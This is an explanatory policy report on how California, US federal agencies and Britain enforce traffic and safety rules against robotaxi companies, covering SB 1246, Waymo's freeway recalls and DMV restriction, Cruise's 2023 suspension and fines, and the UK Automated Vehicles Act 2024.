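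The section containing these deadlines sets no fine for missing them. The DMV cannot renew a company's permit or approve an expansion of its service unless the company certifies that it meets the requirements for the telephone line, the voice device and access to the car's controls. The DMV can also act against the permit directly, but neither measure gives a city any money or moves a car while it is blocking a crew.

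If the December power cut happened again, answering every call within 30 seconds would prevent a 53-minute hold, but it would not provide more people to move the cars.

### What Senate Bill 1246 adds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. It allows a city attorney or county counsel to sue when a robotaxi blocks or interferes with emergency or police operations for more than 30 minutes. The court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle, payable to the city or county that sued.

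The 30 minutes start when an official asks for a local incident technician, a person the company sends to the scene with the authority to drive the car away or have it towed. Suppose a robotaxi stops outside a fire station at 9 p.m., blocking it. A firefighter tries to get a remote assistant to move the car, then asks for a technician at 9:10. The city can seek the $10,000 only if the car is still in the way after 9:40. If the technician clears it at 9:35, the company avoids that penalty even though the car blocked the station for 35 minutes.

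When an official, including a parking officer, requests a technician, the company must send one immediately. It must do the same when it learns that one of its cars is obstructing traffic or emergency access. If a software or communications failure disables much of the fleet in a city, the company must also tell local authorities where the affected cars are. A court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each breach of these duties, even if the road was cleared quickly. The court must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and whether it was isolated, and may make allowance for causes outside the company's reasonable control.

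If the law had applied in December 2025, the three cars that hindered emergency services could have cost Waymo up to $30,000, provided that each stayed for more than 30 minutes after someone requested a technician. The ambulance's 40-minute delay would have qualified only if someone had requested a technician in the first ten minutes. If a court had also found that Waymo failed to send a technician immediately in all 63 cases where someone had to retrieve a car, it could have imposed up to another $315,000, about a third of Waymo's San Francisco parking fines from January 2025 to mid-July 2026.

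Earlier versions of the bill were much stricter. The April column below comes from an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and the May column comes from one by the Assembly Transportation Committee.

| | April 2026 version | May 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | One for every three robotaxis | One for every five | No fixed ratio |
| Who needs a licence | Remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians, all with California licences | The same | Remote drivers only, with a licence valid in California |
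| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes | Within a maximum set by the DMV | Within a reasonable time, under DMV guidelines |
| Clearing an obstruction | 5 minutes if the car can drive, 30 if it needs staff or a tow | The same | No general deadline |
| Penalty for interfering with an emergency | $10,000, with no minimum duration | $10,000, with no minimum duration | Up to $10,000, after 30 minutes |

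Another draft set the technician's deadline at 20 minutes and required companies to meet it at least 90 per cent of the time. The April version also made three violations grounds for suspending a company's permit. Some summaries are out of date. The tracking site GovBuddy, for example, still lists the one-to-three ratio above the enacted text, which does not contain it.

The enacted law still regulates staffing, but less directly. A company must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions identified in its own planning. The staffing duty has an exception for wider telecommunications network failures. A citywide power cut can disrupt mobile service, so the exception might apply on a day like 20 December.

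The DMV must publish quarterly statistics for each manufacturer, based on company records of technicians' response times, obstructions and emergency requests. It does not have to publish such statistics on notices of noncompliance.

### Arguments over staffing and local power

Opponents argued that the bill would regulate a company's methods instead of its results. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) criticised the April version for adding "rigid, prescriptive rules" that departed from performance-based standards. A staffing ratio, for example, would apply equally to a company whose cars almost never need help and one whose cars stall every day.

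Industry opponents made a similar case against the 10-minute arrival rule. They told the Senate committee that some highway exits in California are more than 60 miles apart and that an average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes. The Assembly Transportation Committee also thought a fixed time limit would set companies up to fail, because traffic is unpredictable.

The committee supported the ratio with research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervised automated vehicles best when they had five to watch. With only three, they tended to micromanage and mistake normal driving for a fault, which counts against the April version's ratio. But Bogg and Birrell studied continuous monitoring, whereas Waymo's assistants mostly answer requests from cars, so the study's finding does not show how many assistants should be available.

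The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted the legislature to see how the July 2026 deadlines worked before adding more rules. The enacted law partly met this objection by dropping the ratio and giving companies two years of experience with those deadlines before its own duties begin.

SEIU California, a service workers' union with an interest in the jobs a ratio would create, sponsored the bill and argued that "the impacts are felt at the local level first". *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) made the same point for the state's cities. Companies had no duty to send anyone to the scene, so local emergency crews could be left to deal with the obstruction themselves. SFCTA (2026) supported the bill but sought amendments.

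California and Texas regulate driverless cars at the state level, so local departments can generally only ask Waymo to change how it operates, according to Askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a repost of a news article. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 emergency responders in person. This training helps crews deal with stalled cars, but it also means that crews paid by the city do some of the company's work.

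Companies objected that local enforcement would vary across the state. That was a fair concern about the April version, which didn't make clear whether cities could impose the penalties themselves. Now every city has to apply the same state rules and persuade a court to impose a penalty, although some will no doubt sue more readily than others. The cost of a lawsuit may also deter a small city from pursuing a single $10,000 penalty.

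### The federal letter and bill

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison said these were not rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". That wording treats the problem as a shortcoming in the product, which is the kind of problem NHTSA regulates.

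Morrison told developers to immediately focus their resources on a fix and said the agency would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He noted that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail, but he named no penalty for companies. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reported that NHTSA had not opened an investigation into the issue and that Waymo declined to comment. Because Morrison asked for meetings rather than written replies, the letter did not create a public record of what each company promised.

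Waymo responded more openly to a federal bill later that month. Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district is just south of San Francisco, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would require companies to give first responders standard emergency protocols and run a 24-hour hotline. Officials could also electronically close areas to driverless cars, and companies would have two minutes to comply, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). NHTSA would set the minimum standards.

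In ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), Waymo said that minimum guidelines would give the industry and public safety agencies "a consistent framework". Waymo probably gave up little by supporting the bill. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said that many of the measures were already in place in the city, so the bill would mainly extend them to other states and to Waymo's competitors. Another federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, could instead remove such measures in California. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April would have overridden state and local rules on driverless cars.

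### Deadlines and bans on manoeuvres

A legislature could ban specific manoeuvres near an emergency, such as driving over a fire hose, or require companies to clear their cars within a set time. Violations of a narrow ban can be easier to prove. In Austin, a few seconds of video from a bus camera are enough to show that a car passed an extended stop arm. Emergency scenes vary much more, though, so a ban on crossing hoses would not cover a car that stopped in front of an ambulance. A general ban on interference would cover both, but a court would have to decide what counted as interference.

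A missed deadline is easier to prove when the city holds the evidence. A dispatcher's phone records show whether the company answered within 30 seconds. For the 30-minute threshold, a city needs to know when an official asked for a technician and when the car moved, and call logs and crew radio recordings should usually show both. The two-minute geofencing deadline is harder to check because the company sends the direction to its cars through its own systems. A firefighter who sees a robotaxi in the area after three minutes cannot tell whether the company was late or the car was stuck. From July 2028, companies must acknowledge each message within two minutes, but the acknowledgment will confirm only that they received it.

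Deadlines give companies more choice about how to clear cars faster. They could improve their software, employ more remote assistants, station technicians closer to busy areas or run fewer cars. SB 1246 limits that choice somewhat by requiring a technician even if the company would rather spend the money on software.

A deadline also makes allowance for unusual instructions. In August 2025, during a grass fire beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, the California Highway Patrol directed traffic to reverse along the freeway. A Waymo could not, and an officer spent about 30 minutes moving it. Reversing on a freeway is normally dangerous, so a company could sensibly program its cars never to do it, even though that rule failed in this emergency.

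The main weakness of a 30-minute threshold is that most of the harm may happen before it is reached. California's $10,000 penalty would not have applied to the Austin case if the ambulance crew did lose only seconds, or even if the car had blocked them for ten minutes and a patient had died. The April version of SB 1246 would have covered both cases because it penalised any interference with an emergency, however brief.

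## Recalls, permit restrictions and suspensions

California's $10,000 penalty for blocking an emergency crew applies to one car in one place. If the fault is in software that every car runs, regulators may need to act on the whole fleet. In the United States, they can do this through a federal recall, which repairs the cars, or a state permit, which controls whether and where they may drive.

### How a federal recall works

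NHTSA's main power comes from a federal law that requires manufacturers to fix any defect that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. A fault that makes cars repeat a dangerous traffic violation can count as a defect, but a single violation does not prove that one exists. NHTSA does not license robotaxi companies or approve their software in advance.

The company itself usually determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, and it then has five working days to notify NHTSA. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can limit where the cars drive, and a Safety Board decides whether to issue a recall. NHTSA can also investigate, request a recall and eventually order one, but it may then have to prove the defect in court, so orders are rare.

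This is why companies describe most recalls as voluntary. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes a Waymo representative calling the company's June 2026 freeway recall voluntary. It was voluntary in that NHTSA had not ordered it, but once Waymo decided that the defect existed, the law required the company to file.

The filing describes the defect, the number of vehicles affected, how the company discovered the problem and what it will do about it. A company can file before it has a remedy. When Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads in spring 2026, it had only tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA told it to submit an amended filing describing the actual repair.

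An ordinary carmaker that issues a recall has to persuade thousands of owners to bring their cars in. Waymo owns all of its recalled cars, so it has nobody to notify and can install new software on the whole fleet within days. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging the freeway recall, NHTSA gave Waymo its usual reminder that selling equipment that fails federal standards is illegal. That reminder matters to a carmaker with unsold stock, but it is nearly irrelevant to Waymo, which keeps its cars and sells rides.

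After filing a recall, the company must send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. The agency can open a recall query if it suspects the repair failed, as it did over school buses. But the agency does not have to test the new software before the cars use it, so the company normally decides when a repair is good enough.

### What a state can do with a permit

In California, the DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in them. A company applies to the DMV for approval to operate in an operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions its cars are designed for. CPUC (2026) explained in a letter about a Waymo filing that the DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and that the company needs the DMV's approval again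 before expanding to new areas. The DMV can therefore put pressure on a company by refusing an expansion, without restricting its existing service.

In deciding whether to act, the California DMV expects to rely on notices of noncompliance, public reports, and the operating data that companies must now send it every month or quarter. The 2026 rules let it cut the number of cars in an area, shorten their hours, close certain types of road to them, or require an employee to ride along. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem, according to the California State Assembly.

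Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. The California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* already set a 30-day notice period for deployment permits, and a separate section set 15 days for testing permits unless safety required immediate action.

The older version of California's *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.20* listed an open federal recall of the driving technology as a ground for immediate suspension. This made sense for a dangerous car that nobody had repaired, but it also gave companies a reason to delay reporting defects. A company could reduce its risk of suspension by waiting until its new software was ready, then filing and finishing the recall at almost the same time. The federal five-day deadline only partly prevents this, because it starts when the company decides that it has a defect.

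Federal and state regulators can also reach different conclusions about the same repair. In October 2021, a car from the robotaxi developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California after a rounding error shut down its driving system. NHTSA accepted the company's corrected code as a sufficient remedy for the three recalled cars. California's DMV, which had withdrawn the company's permit, let Pony.ai resume in late 2022 only with a safety driver.

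The CPUC can suspend a company's passenger service or fine it for misleading the commission. In Texas, the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict, suspend or revoke a company's authorisation under the 2025 law if its cars endanger the public. Passing a stopped school bus might count as endangering the public, but stopping in a tow-away zone probably would not.

### Thirteen entries into construction zones

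On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more Waymos did the same on 19 April. The next day the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents, and it limited freeway driving until the cars had better information about closures.

The problem recurred on 18 May, when seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the causes.

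Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 12 June, four days after its Safety Board decided on one. The original version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which is Waymo's own account, gives two possible causes: the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second possible cause resembles the school bus fault, in which the software prioritised clearing a path over staying still.

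Waymo installed a software update between 16 and 29 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the amended version published by NHTSA. The update was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

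*Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report Waymo's return to freeways until 29 July. Waymo may have started with only a few cars or without paying passengers. If so, the software had faced only limited freeway traffic during its first month.

### The November order

Waymo's cars had another eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The eight presumably include the three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The Interstate 280 encounter with the highway patrol happened the next day.

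On 11 November, the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The order barred the company from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Groveman said the vehicles' repeated entries into construction zones were an imminent hazard because workers and equipment were there. The public did not learn of the order until 17 November.

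The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not published a passing threshold or a timetable. Waymo can still collect evidence by testing on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel.

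Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips outside California, where the order did not apply. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had freeway service as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The California order therefore affected service in three other states, probably because Waymo could not easily explain why cars too hazardous for a California freeway were safe on one in Arizona.

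On 19 November, Waymo filed a second freeway recall, numbered 26E086, this time without a remedy. It covered 4,488 vehicles and included the company's newer sixth-generation driving system, which the June recall did not cover. The same day, Waymo also recalled cars that did not respond properly to police directing traffic by hand, but it had already finished the software update for that problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

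The California restriction was still in force at the start of December, with no announced date for a return to freeways. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on the freeway remedy and that the only fix for the time being was to keep the cars off freeways.

The main difference between this halt and the one in May is who can end it. Waymo's recall filing describes the earlier restrictions as decisions by its own committee, and the company began returning to freeways nine days after it started updating the software. Groveman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that "prior restrictions and corrective actions" had followed the May incidents, which leaves open whether the DMV had formally imposed any of them. The DMV clearly did impose the November restrictions, so Waymo needs its agreement to return to California's freeways. In the other three states, Waymo could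 return whenever it judged the cars ready, unless a regulator there intervened.

### Why the first remedy did not hold

The June update may have fixed the situations Waymo had studied without fixing the general problem. The Phoenix cars missed signs at closed ramps, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones from a neighbouring lane. Road crews set up closures in many ways and often move them overnight. A car that has learned to recognise one layout could still misread another, and a list of planned closures will not help if the crew starts early or changes the lane.

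The new recall concerns closed freeway lanes, while the old one concerned construction zones. Waymo could argue that this is a different defect, and it described the recent episodes as "largely isolated incidents". The DMV treated them as a recurrence of the same problem. The DMV's view is more convincing on road safety grounds, because a worker behind the cones is in the same danger whichever part of the software failed.

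It is also possible that the update worked at first but a later software release weakened it, since a new release had contributed to the school bus violations. The reported freeway incidents start on 1 October, more than three months after the cars began to return, which would fit a later change. But that gap would equally fit a slow return to freeways in the summer, and 1 October may be the start of the period Waymo reviewed.

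The number of entries did not fall much. Waymo listed 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet was larger by the autumn, and the company had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so the rate per freeway mile may have dropped considerably. The entries also came in groups, with seven cars making the same mistake on one day in May. Cars running the same software can all fail at the same closure, so the number of closures they got wrong may be a better measure than the number of cars.

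Part of the remedy was meant to make an entry less dangerous by slowing the car and involving a remote assistant. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, and this part may have worked. Judging whether it worked would require knowing how fast each car was travelling and how soon it left, not just the number of entries.

Waymo probably had too little time to find out whether the cars had stopped entering closures. In the spring, entries happened on three dates in 38 days, or about once every 13 days. At that rate, even if test cars had driven as much as the whole fleet for the nine days between the start of the update and the return, the old software would have had about an even chance of producing no entries. Simulations and staged closures can add evidence, but only about layouts that engineers think to include. For the next return, the DMV could ask Waymo how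 many real closures its supervised cars had encountered and how often the person behind the wheel had to take over.

### Cruise's suspension and fines

The DMV had far fewer options when it dealt with Cruise in 2023. That August, days after the CPUC allowed the company to offer paid rides around the clock, its cars blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could suspend or revoke the permit but had no formal power to shrink the fleet, so it negotiated with Cruise, which agreed to halve it.

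On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit them and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, dragging them about 20 feet.

The California DMV said in its suspension order that it learned of this second movement from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the complete video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger of the pull-over and its finding that the company had misrepresented safety information. In a statement published by Automotive Fleet, the department said there was "no set time for a suspension".

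Cruise denied that it had hidden the footage. Lawyers it hired to review its conduct reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to play the whole video for regulators but sometimes had connection problems. The lawyers also found that the employees did not mention the dragging and relied on the video to show it, so regulators had to notice it themselves.

The later penalties came from three other authorities:

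| Date | Authority | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of both driverless permits | Driving and withheld information |
| November 2023 | Cruise, under federal recall law | Recall of 950 cars | Driving, specifically what the cars did after a crash |
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 penalty | Misleading the commission by leaving out information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty | Incomplete reports under a federal order on reporting crashes |
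| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

The three fines total $2,112,500, and all were for what Cruise told or failed to tell the government, not for hitting or dragging the pedestrian. Cruise also reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million in a settlement for the injuries, but no regulator imposed that payment.

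Regulators have good reasons to punish a company for withholding information. They see very little of what a driverless fleet does and depend on the company for video and sensor data. If the penalty for hiding a bad crash were no greater than for reporting it, companies would have an obvious reason to hide it. The fines also had a clearer legal basis than a fine for the driving, because a report is either complete or incomplete, while no traffic rule had been written for a car with a person trapped underneath.

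The DMV suspended Cruise both for its software's dangerous driving and for the company's failure to disclose the dragging at first, so the case does not show that dangerous driving alone leads to large penalties. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, the DMV might have accepted a recall and a smaller fleet, but it is impossible to know.

The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines. The company never got its driverless permits back in California, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after investing more than $10 billion. GM cited increasing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was probably only part of the cause.

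### Comparing speed, proof and cost

The Waymo and Cruise cases give a rough idea of how the tools differ in practice.

| Tool | Time taken | What someone must establish | Cost to the company | Effect on riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own pause | 1 day after the May 2026 entries | Nothing | Lost or slower freeway trips | Longer rides |
| Federal recall | 25 days to file and 42 to update every car | A safety defect, usually accepted by the company | Engineering work, with little lost business if the cars keep running | Little, unless the company also pauses |
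| Permit restriction | 6 days after the Burlingame entries | An unreasonable risk, or an imminent hazard for immediate action | Loss of the restricted service until the DMV agrees to its return | Longer rides |
| Immediate suspension | 22 days after the Cruise collision | A safety need for immediate action | All driverless business in the state | No driverless service |

The recall was slow because the company had to find the fault and write new software. The cars were already off the freeways, so the delay put nobody in danger. Without that pause, the recall would have been much riskier, because the defective cars would have kept driving while the engineers worked.

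The DMV acted faster against Waymo in November 2026 than it had against Cruise in 2023, but the decision was also easier. The DMV already knew about the May incidents, the I-280 video was public, and the restriction left Waymo with most of its business. In the Cruise case, the DMV first had to obtain the full video, and it suspended Cruise 11 days after receiving it.

The DMV can act without first proving an unreasonable risk in court. The 2026 rules do not define the term, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. This helps the department move quickly when workers are in danger, but it makes its decisions hard to predict. A company might reasonably ask whether three entries into a closure would have been enough, or whether the viral video made the difference.

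Restrictions can also create risks elsewhere. Human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, where there are junctions and pedestrians, so keeping robotaxis off freeways may not make every trip safer. A full suspension would move riders into cars with human drivers. Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than people do, and if that is even roughly right, suspending them all because of the risk at closed freeway lanes could cause more injuries than it prevented. This is a strong argument for a narrow restriction over a suspension, but not for doing nothing, because people working in the closed lanes can still be at risk even if the cars have a good average record.

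### The ladder of responses

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of how regulators should choose between mild and severe measures. Its enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion and rises through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and licence suspension to licence revocation. A regulator should normally start at the bottom, move up if the company does not cooperate, and move back down when it does. The base is widest because most cases should end there.

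Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when a company knows that severe penalties are available. But a regulator whose only penalty is drastic will hardly ever be willing to use it, and companies will know this. The DMV was in that position with Cruise in August 2023. Halving the fleet was a sensible response, but it depended on Cruise's consent.

California's current powers fit the pyramid unevenly:

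| Step | What California can do to a robotaxi company |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Hold meetings and rely on the company's own pause |
| Warning | Send a notice of noncompliance or a request for information |
| Civil penalty | No fine for an ordinary moving violation; court penalties for some emergency obstructions from July 2028 |
| Criminal penalty | Available for some dishonesty, but of little use against a driving error |
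| Permit restriction | Limit the cars' number, hours, roads or conditions |
| Suspension | Stop driverless operation until the DMV is satisfied |
| Revocation | Withdraw the permit |

The original pyramid did not include permit restrictions, but they make up much of the range of measures less severe than a suspension. The freeway case roughly followed the theory, because Waymo paused voluntarily after the May entries and the DMV imposed a restriction when the problem returned.

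The biggest gap is in enforcement against minor violations. Suppose a fleet makes 300 illegal U-turns in a quarter, all at quiet junctions and without a crash. The DMV can collect notices and question the company, but it may struggle to show an unreasonable risk, so it might be unable to do more. A human driver with a similar habit would face fines, points and eventually probation.

A civil penalty that rose with each repeated violation would fill part of this gap, and an order to correct a specific fault by a set date would also help. California's abandoned 60-day rule would have come close to providing such an order. Britain's new licensing law includes both fines and compliance notices.

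*Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), by Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, argues that escalating enforcement one step at a time can be the wrong approach when a mistake could be catastrophic. If a car has driven at speed towards a road crew, a regulator should not wait for a second warning, and California's has the power to act immediately against an imminent hazard.

The pyramid also works best on companies that could comply but would prefer not to. Waymo took its cars off freeways within a day of the May entries, which suggests it was willing to act but wrongly believed it had fixed the problem. A fine in June would have given it another reason to get the software right, but would not have helped its engineers predict which closures the cars would misread in October. A formal restriction in May could have done more, because the DMV could have asked for evidence from real closures before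 letting the cars return.

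## National licensing regimes outside the United States

Britain has passed a law that provides for fines and repair orders for violations too minor to justify suspending a whole fleet, which is the main gap in California's powers. Most of the law is not yet in force, and London had no driverless passenger service in autumn 2026. Germany, Japan and China already allow driverless cars but mostly rely on permits and approvals, and only China has a well-documented case of a fleet being withdrawn from service.

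### Who answers for a driverless car in Britain

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport authorises vehicles that can drive themselves "safely and legally". A car travels legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so a car can be authorised even if it might occasionally break a rule. This avoids a problem with California's 2024 bill, under which a single proven offence could in theory have put a permit in doubt.

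Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle still meets this standard. The government expects this to be the developer or the manufacturer, according to its guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). The company must be of good repute and financial standing, and a public register will list the company responsible for each vehicle.

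If a car can travel with nobody in the driver's seat, the Act also requires a licensed no-user-in-charge operator to oversee the journey and to detect and respond to problems on the way. One company can be both developer and operator, as Waymo probably would be. If the roles were split, the developer would be responsible for software that misread a red light, and the operator for a stalled car whose requests for help went unanswered. A case like the one in Austin, where a remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus, could involve both companies.

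The Act also covers cars that drive themselves with a responsible person in the driver's seat. Under its second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), this person is the "user-in-charge" while the system is driving and they are in a position to take control. With some exceptions, they do not commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The car may ask them to take over by the end of a set period, and it must keep driving safely and legally until then. Once they take control, they are an ordinary driver again. Robotaxi passengers are not users-in-charge and, according to the guidance, are not responsible for how the car behaves.

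### Britain's sanctions for a traffic infraction

The mildest formal sanction is a compliance notice, which orders the company to take steps that make similar infractions less likely. It must give the government's reasons and a deadline, and it can specify a result without saying how to achieve it. If a fleet kept making a banned right turn at one junction, for example, a notice could require the turns to stop within 30 days, and the company could either change its software or reroute its cars. California's abandoned 60-day rule would have worked similarly, but only after a court had convicted the company.

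A redress notice requires the company to put right the trouble its cars have caused road users. Road users are defined to include people "exercising statutory functions in relation to roads", so a council that had to send staff to deal with stalled robotaxis might be able to benefit from a notice, although nobody has tested this.

The government can also fine the self-driving entity when one of its vehicles commits an infraction. Section 36 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows it to fine either company for breaking a regulatory requirement or failing to comply with a notice. If the banned right turns continued after the 30 days, the self-driving entity could be fined for missing the deadline as well as for the turns.

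The most severe sanction is to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government can do this without the company's agreement if an authorised vehicle "has committed a traffic infraction", and the section does not require the infraction to be serious or repeated. An authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so in theory the government could take a whole fleet off the road because one vehicle made an illegal turn. It can also suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected infraction, but must lift the suspension after the investigation unless it needs time to take further action.

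A minister is unlikely to go that far over one turn, and the company would have a right of appeal. The broad power is still useful because the regulator would not have to argue about whether a series of minor violations amounted to an unreasonable risk, as California's DMV might have to. The government can also vary an authorisation, perhaps so that the cars may no longer drive themselves on motorways, much like the restriction California imposed on Waymo in November 2026.

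The Secretary of State can issue an information notice to find out "whether, how or why" a car committed an infraction. The notice must set a deadline for the reply, which California's rules do not require. British regulations may also require each company to nominate a person responsible for the information it provides, which might discourage incomplete answers like the one Cruise gave in 2023.

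Only the Secretary of State can impose these sanctions. A police officer who saw an empty car run a red light could not fine the company, so enforcement would depend on the officer's report reaching the department and the department acting on it. California has the same weakness, but Britain's department could at least fine the company once it had the report.

The Act's rules on authorisation, operator licensing and the user-in-charge are not yet in force. The Department for Transport expects them to take effect in late 2027, along with the Act's other remaining provisions (*Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, 2026).

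### What the pilot permits cover

The part of the Act on passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026. A company that wants to run a pilot without a safety driver needs up to three approvals:

| Approval | What it does |
|---|---|
| Vehicle special order | Exempts the car from rules that it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended |
| Listing under a 2018 law | Recognises the car as capable of driving itself safely |
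| Automated passenger services permit | Allows the company to carry passengers |

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) handles passenger permits for the Secretary of State and can vary, suspend or withdraw them. The permits last up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The draft regulations allowed the government to act against a permit if its holder broke a permit condition. Schedule 6 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also allows compliance notices against permit holders who break the scheme's rules.

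These sanctions apply to breaches of the permit scheme, so whether a red-light violation could lead to them may depend on the conditions in the company's permit. If the permit requires the cars to obey traffic law, running a red light would breach it. Without that condition, the government might have to rely on its control over the special order, which comes with safety conditions written for each pilot.

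The reporting rules are stricter than California's. Companies will have to report traffic infractions as well as collisions. Reports will be due within 24 hours of the company learning about an incident, within 30 days, or at regular intervals, depending on the incident's category under the special order. Unlike in California, a company would have to report an illegal turn that it found in its own recordings, even if no officer had seen it. Finding the turn could be difficult, however, if the software had classified it as legal.

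Local authorities have most of their influence before the service starts. For a service resembling a taxi, DVSA must ask each local taxi licensing authority for consent. In London, that authority is Transport for London (TfL). If TfL does not answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. The permit then replaces ordinary taxi and private hire licensing for that service, so TfL could not suspend the company's licence as it could a minicab firm's.

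The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the government should eventually transfer the power to issue permits to Transport for London (TfL). Until then, the committee wants TfL to insist on clear plans for sharing data and dealing with emergency services before it consents to a permit. This is sensible because TfL will have little power to demand them afterwards. The case for national control is that a company would otherwise have to satisfy a different regulator in each area, although it already needs consent from each one under the current scheme. By October, TfL had not published its guidance on how it would decide whether to consent.

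According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September. Transport for London had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles rather than under the new driverless permit. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel and is legally responsible for the whole journey, even when the software is driving, so police can ticket that driver as usual. When the article was published, no company had completed the first stage of the driverless permit process in London.

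### How a bus-lane penalty would reach a driverless car

London needs no new law to enforce parking and bus-lane rules against driverless vehicles, because the vehicle's owner must pay the civil penalty. A borough or Transport for London issues a penalty charge notice and normally assumes that the owner is the registered keeper. A parking officer can leave the notice on the windscreen. If a camera records a car in a bus lane, the authority looks up the number plate and posts the notice.

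The owner can pay or challenge the notice. If the authority rejects the challenge, the owner can appeal to an independent adjudicator. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal, which hears these appeals in Wales and in England outside London, says an authority can register an unpaid penalty as a debt at the Traffic Enforcement Centre in Northampton and obtain an order to recover it. London has its own tribunal but uses the same centre for debts.

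A driverless pilot car would have a registered keeper like any other car, so the council could send the penalty notice to that keeper. If a leasing company owned the fleet, the notice could go to a business with no control over the software, as in North Carolina. Britain's Act should reduce this problem after 2027. The council would still collect its penalty from the owner, but if the cars keep using bus lanes, the government will be able to issue a separate compliance notice to the self-driving entity, which is the company able to correct the fault.

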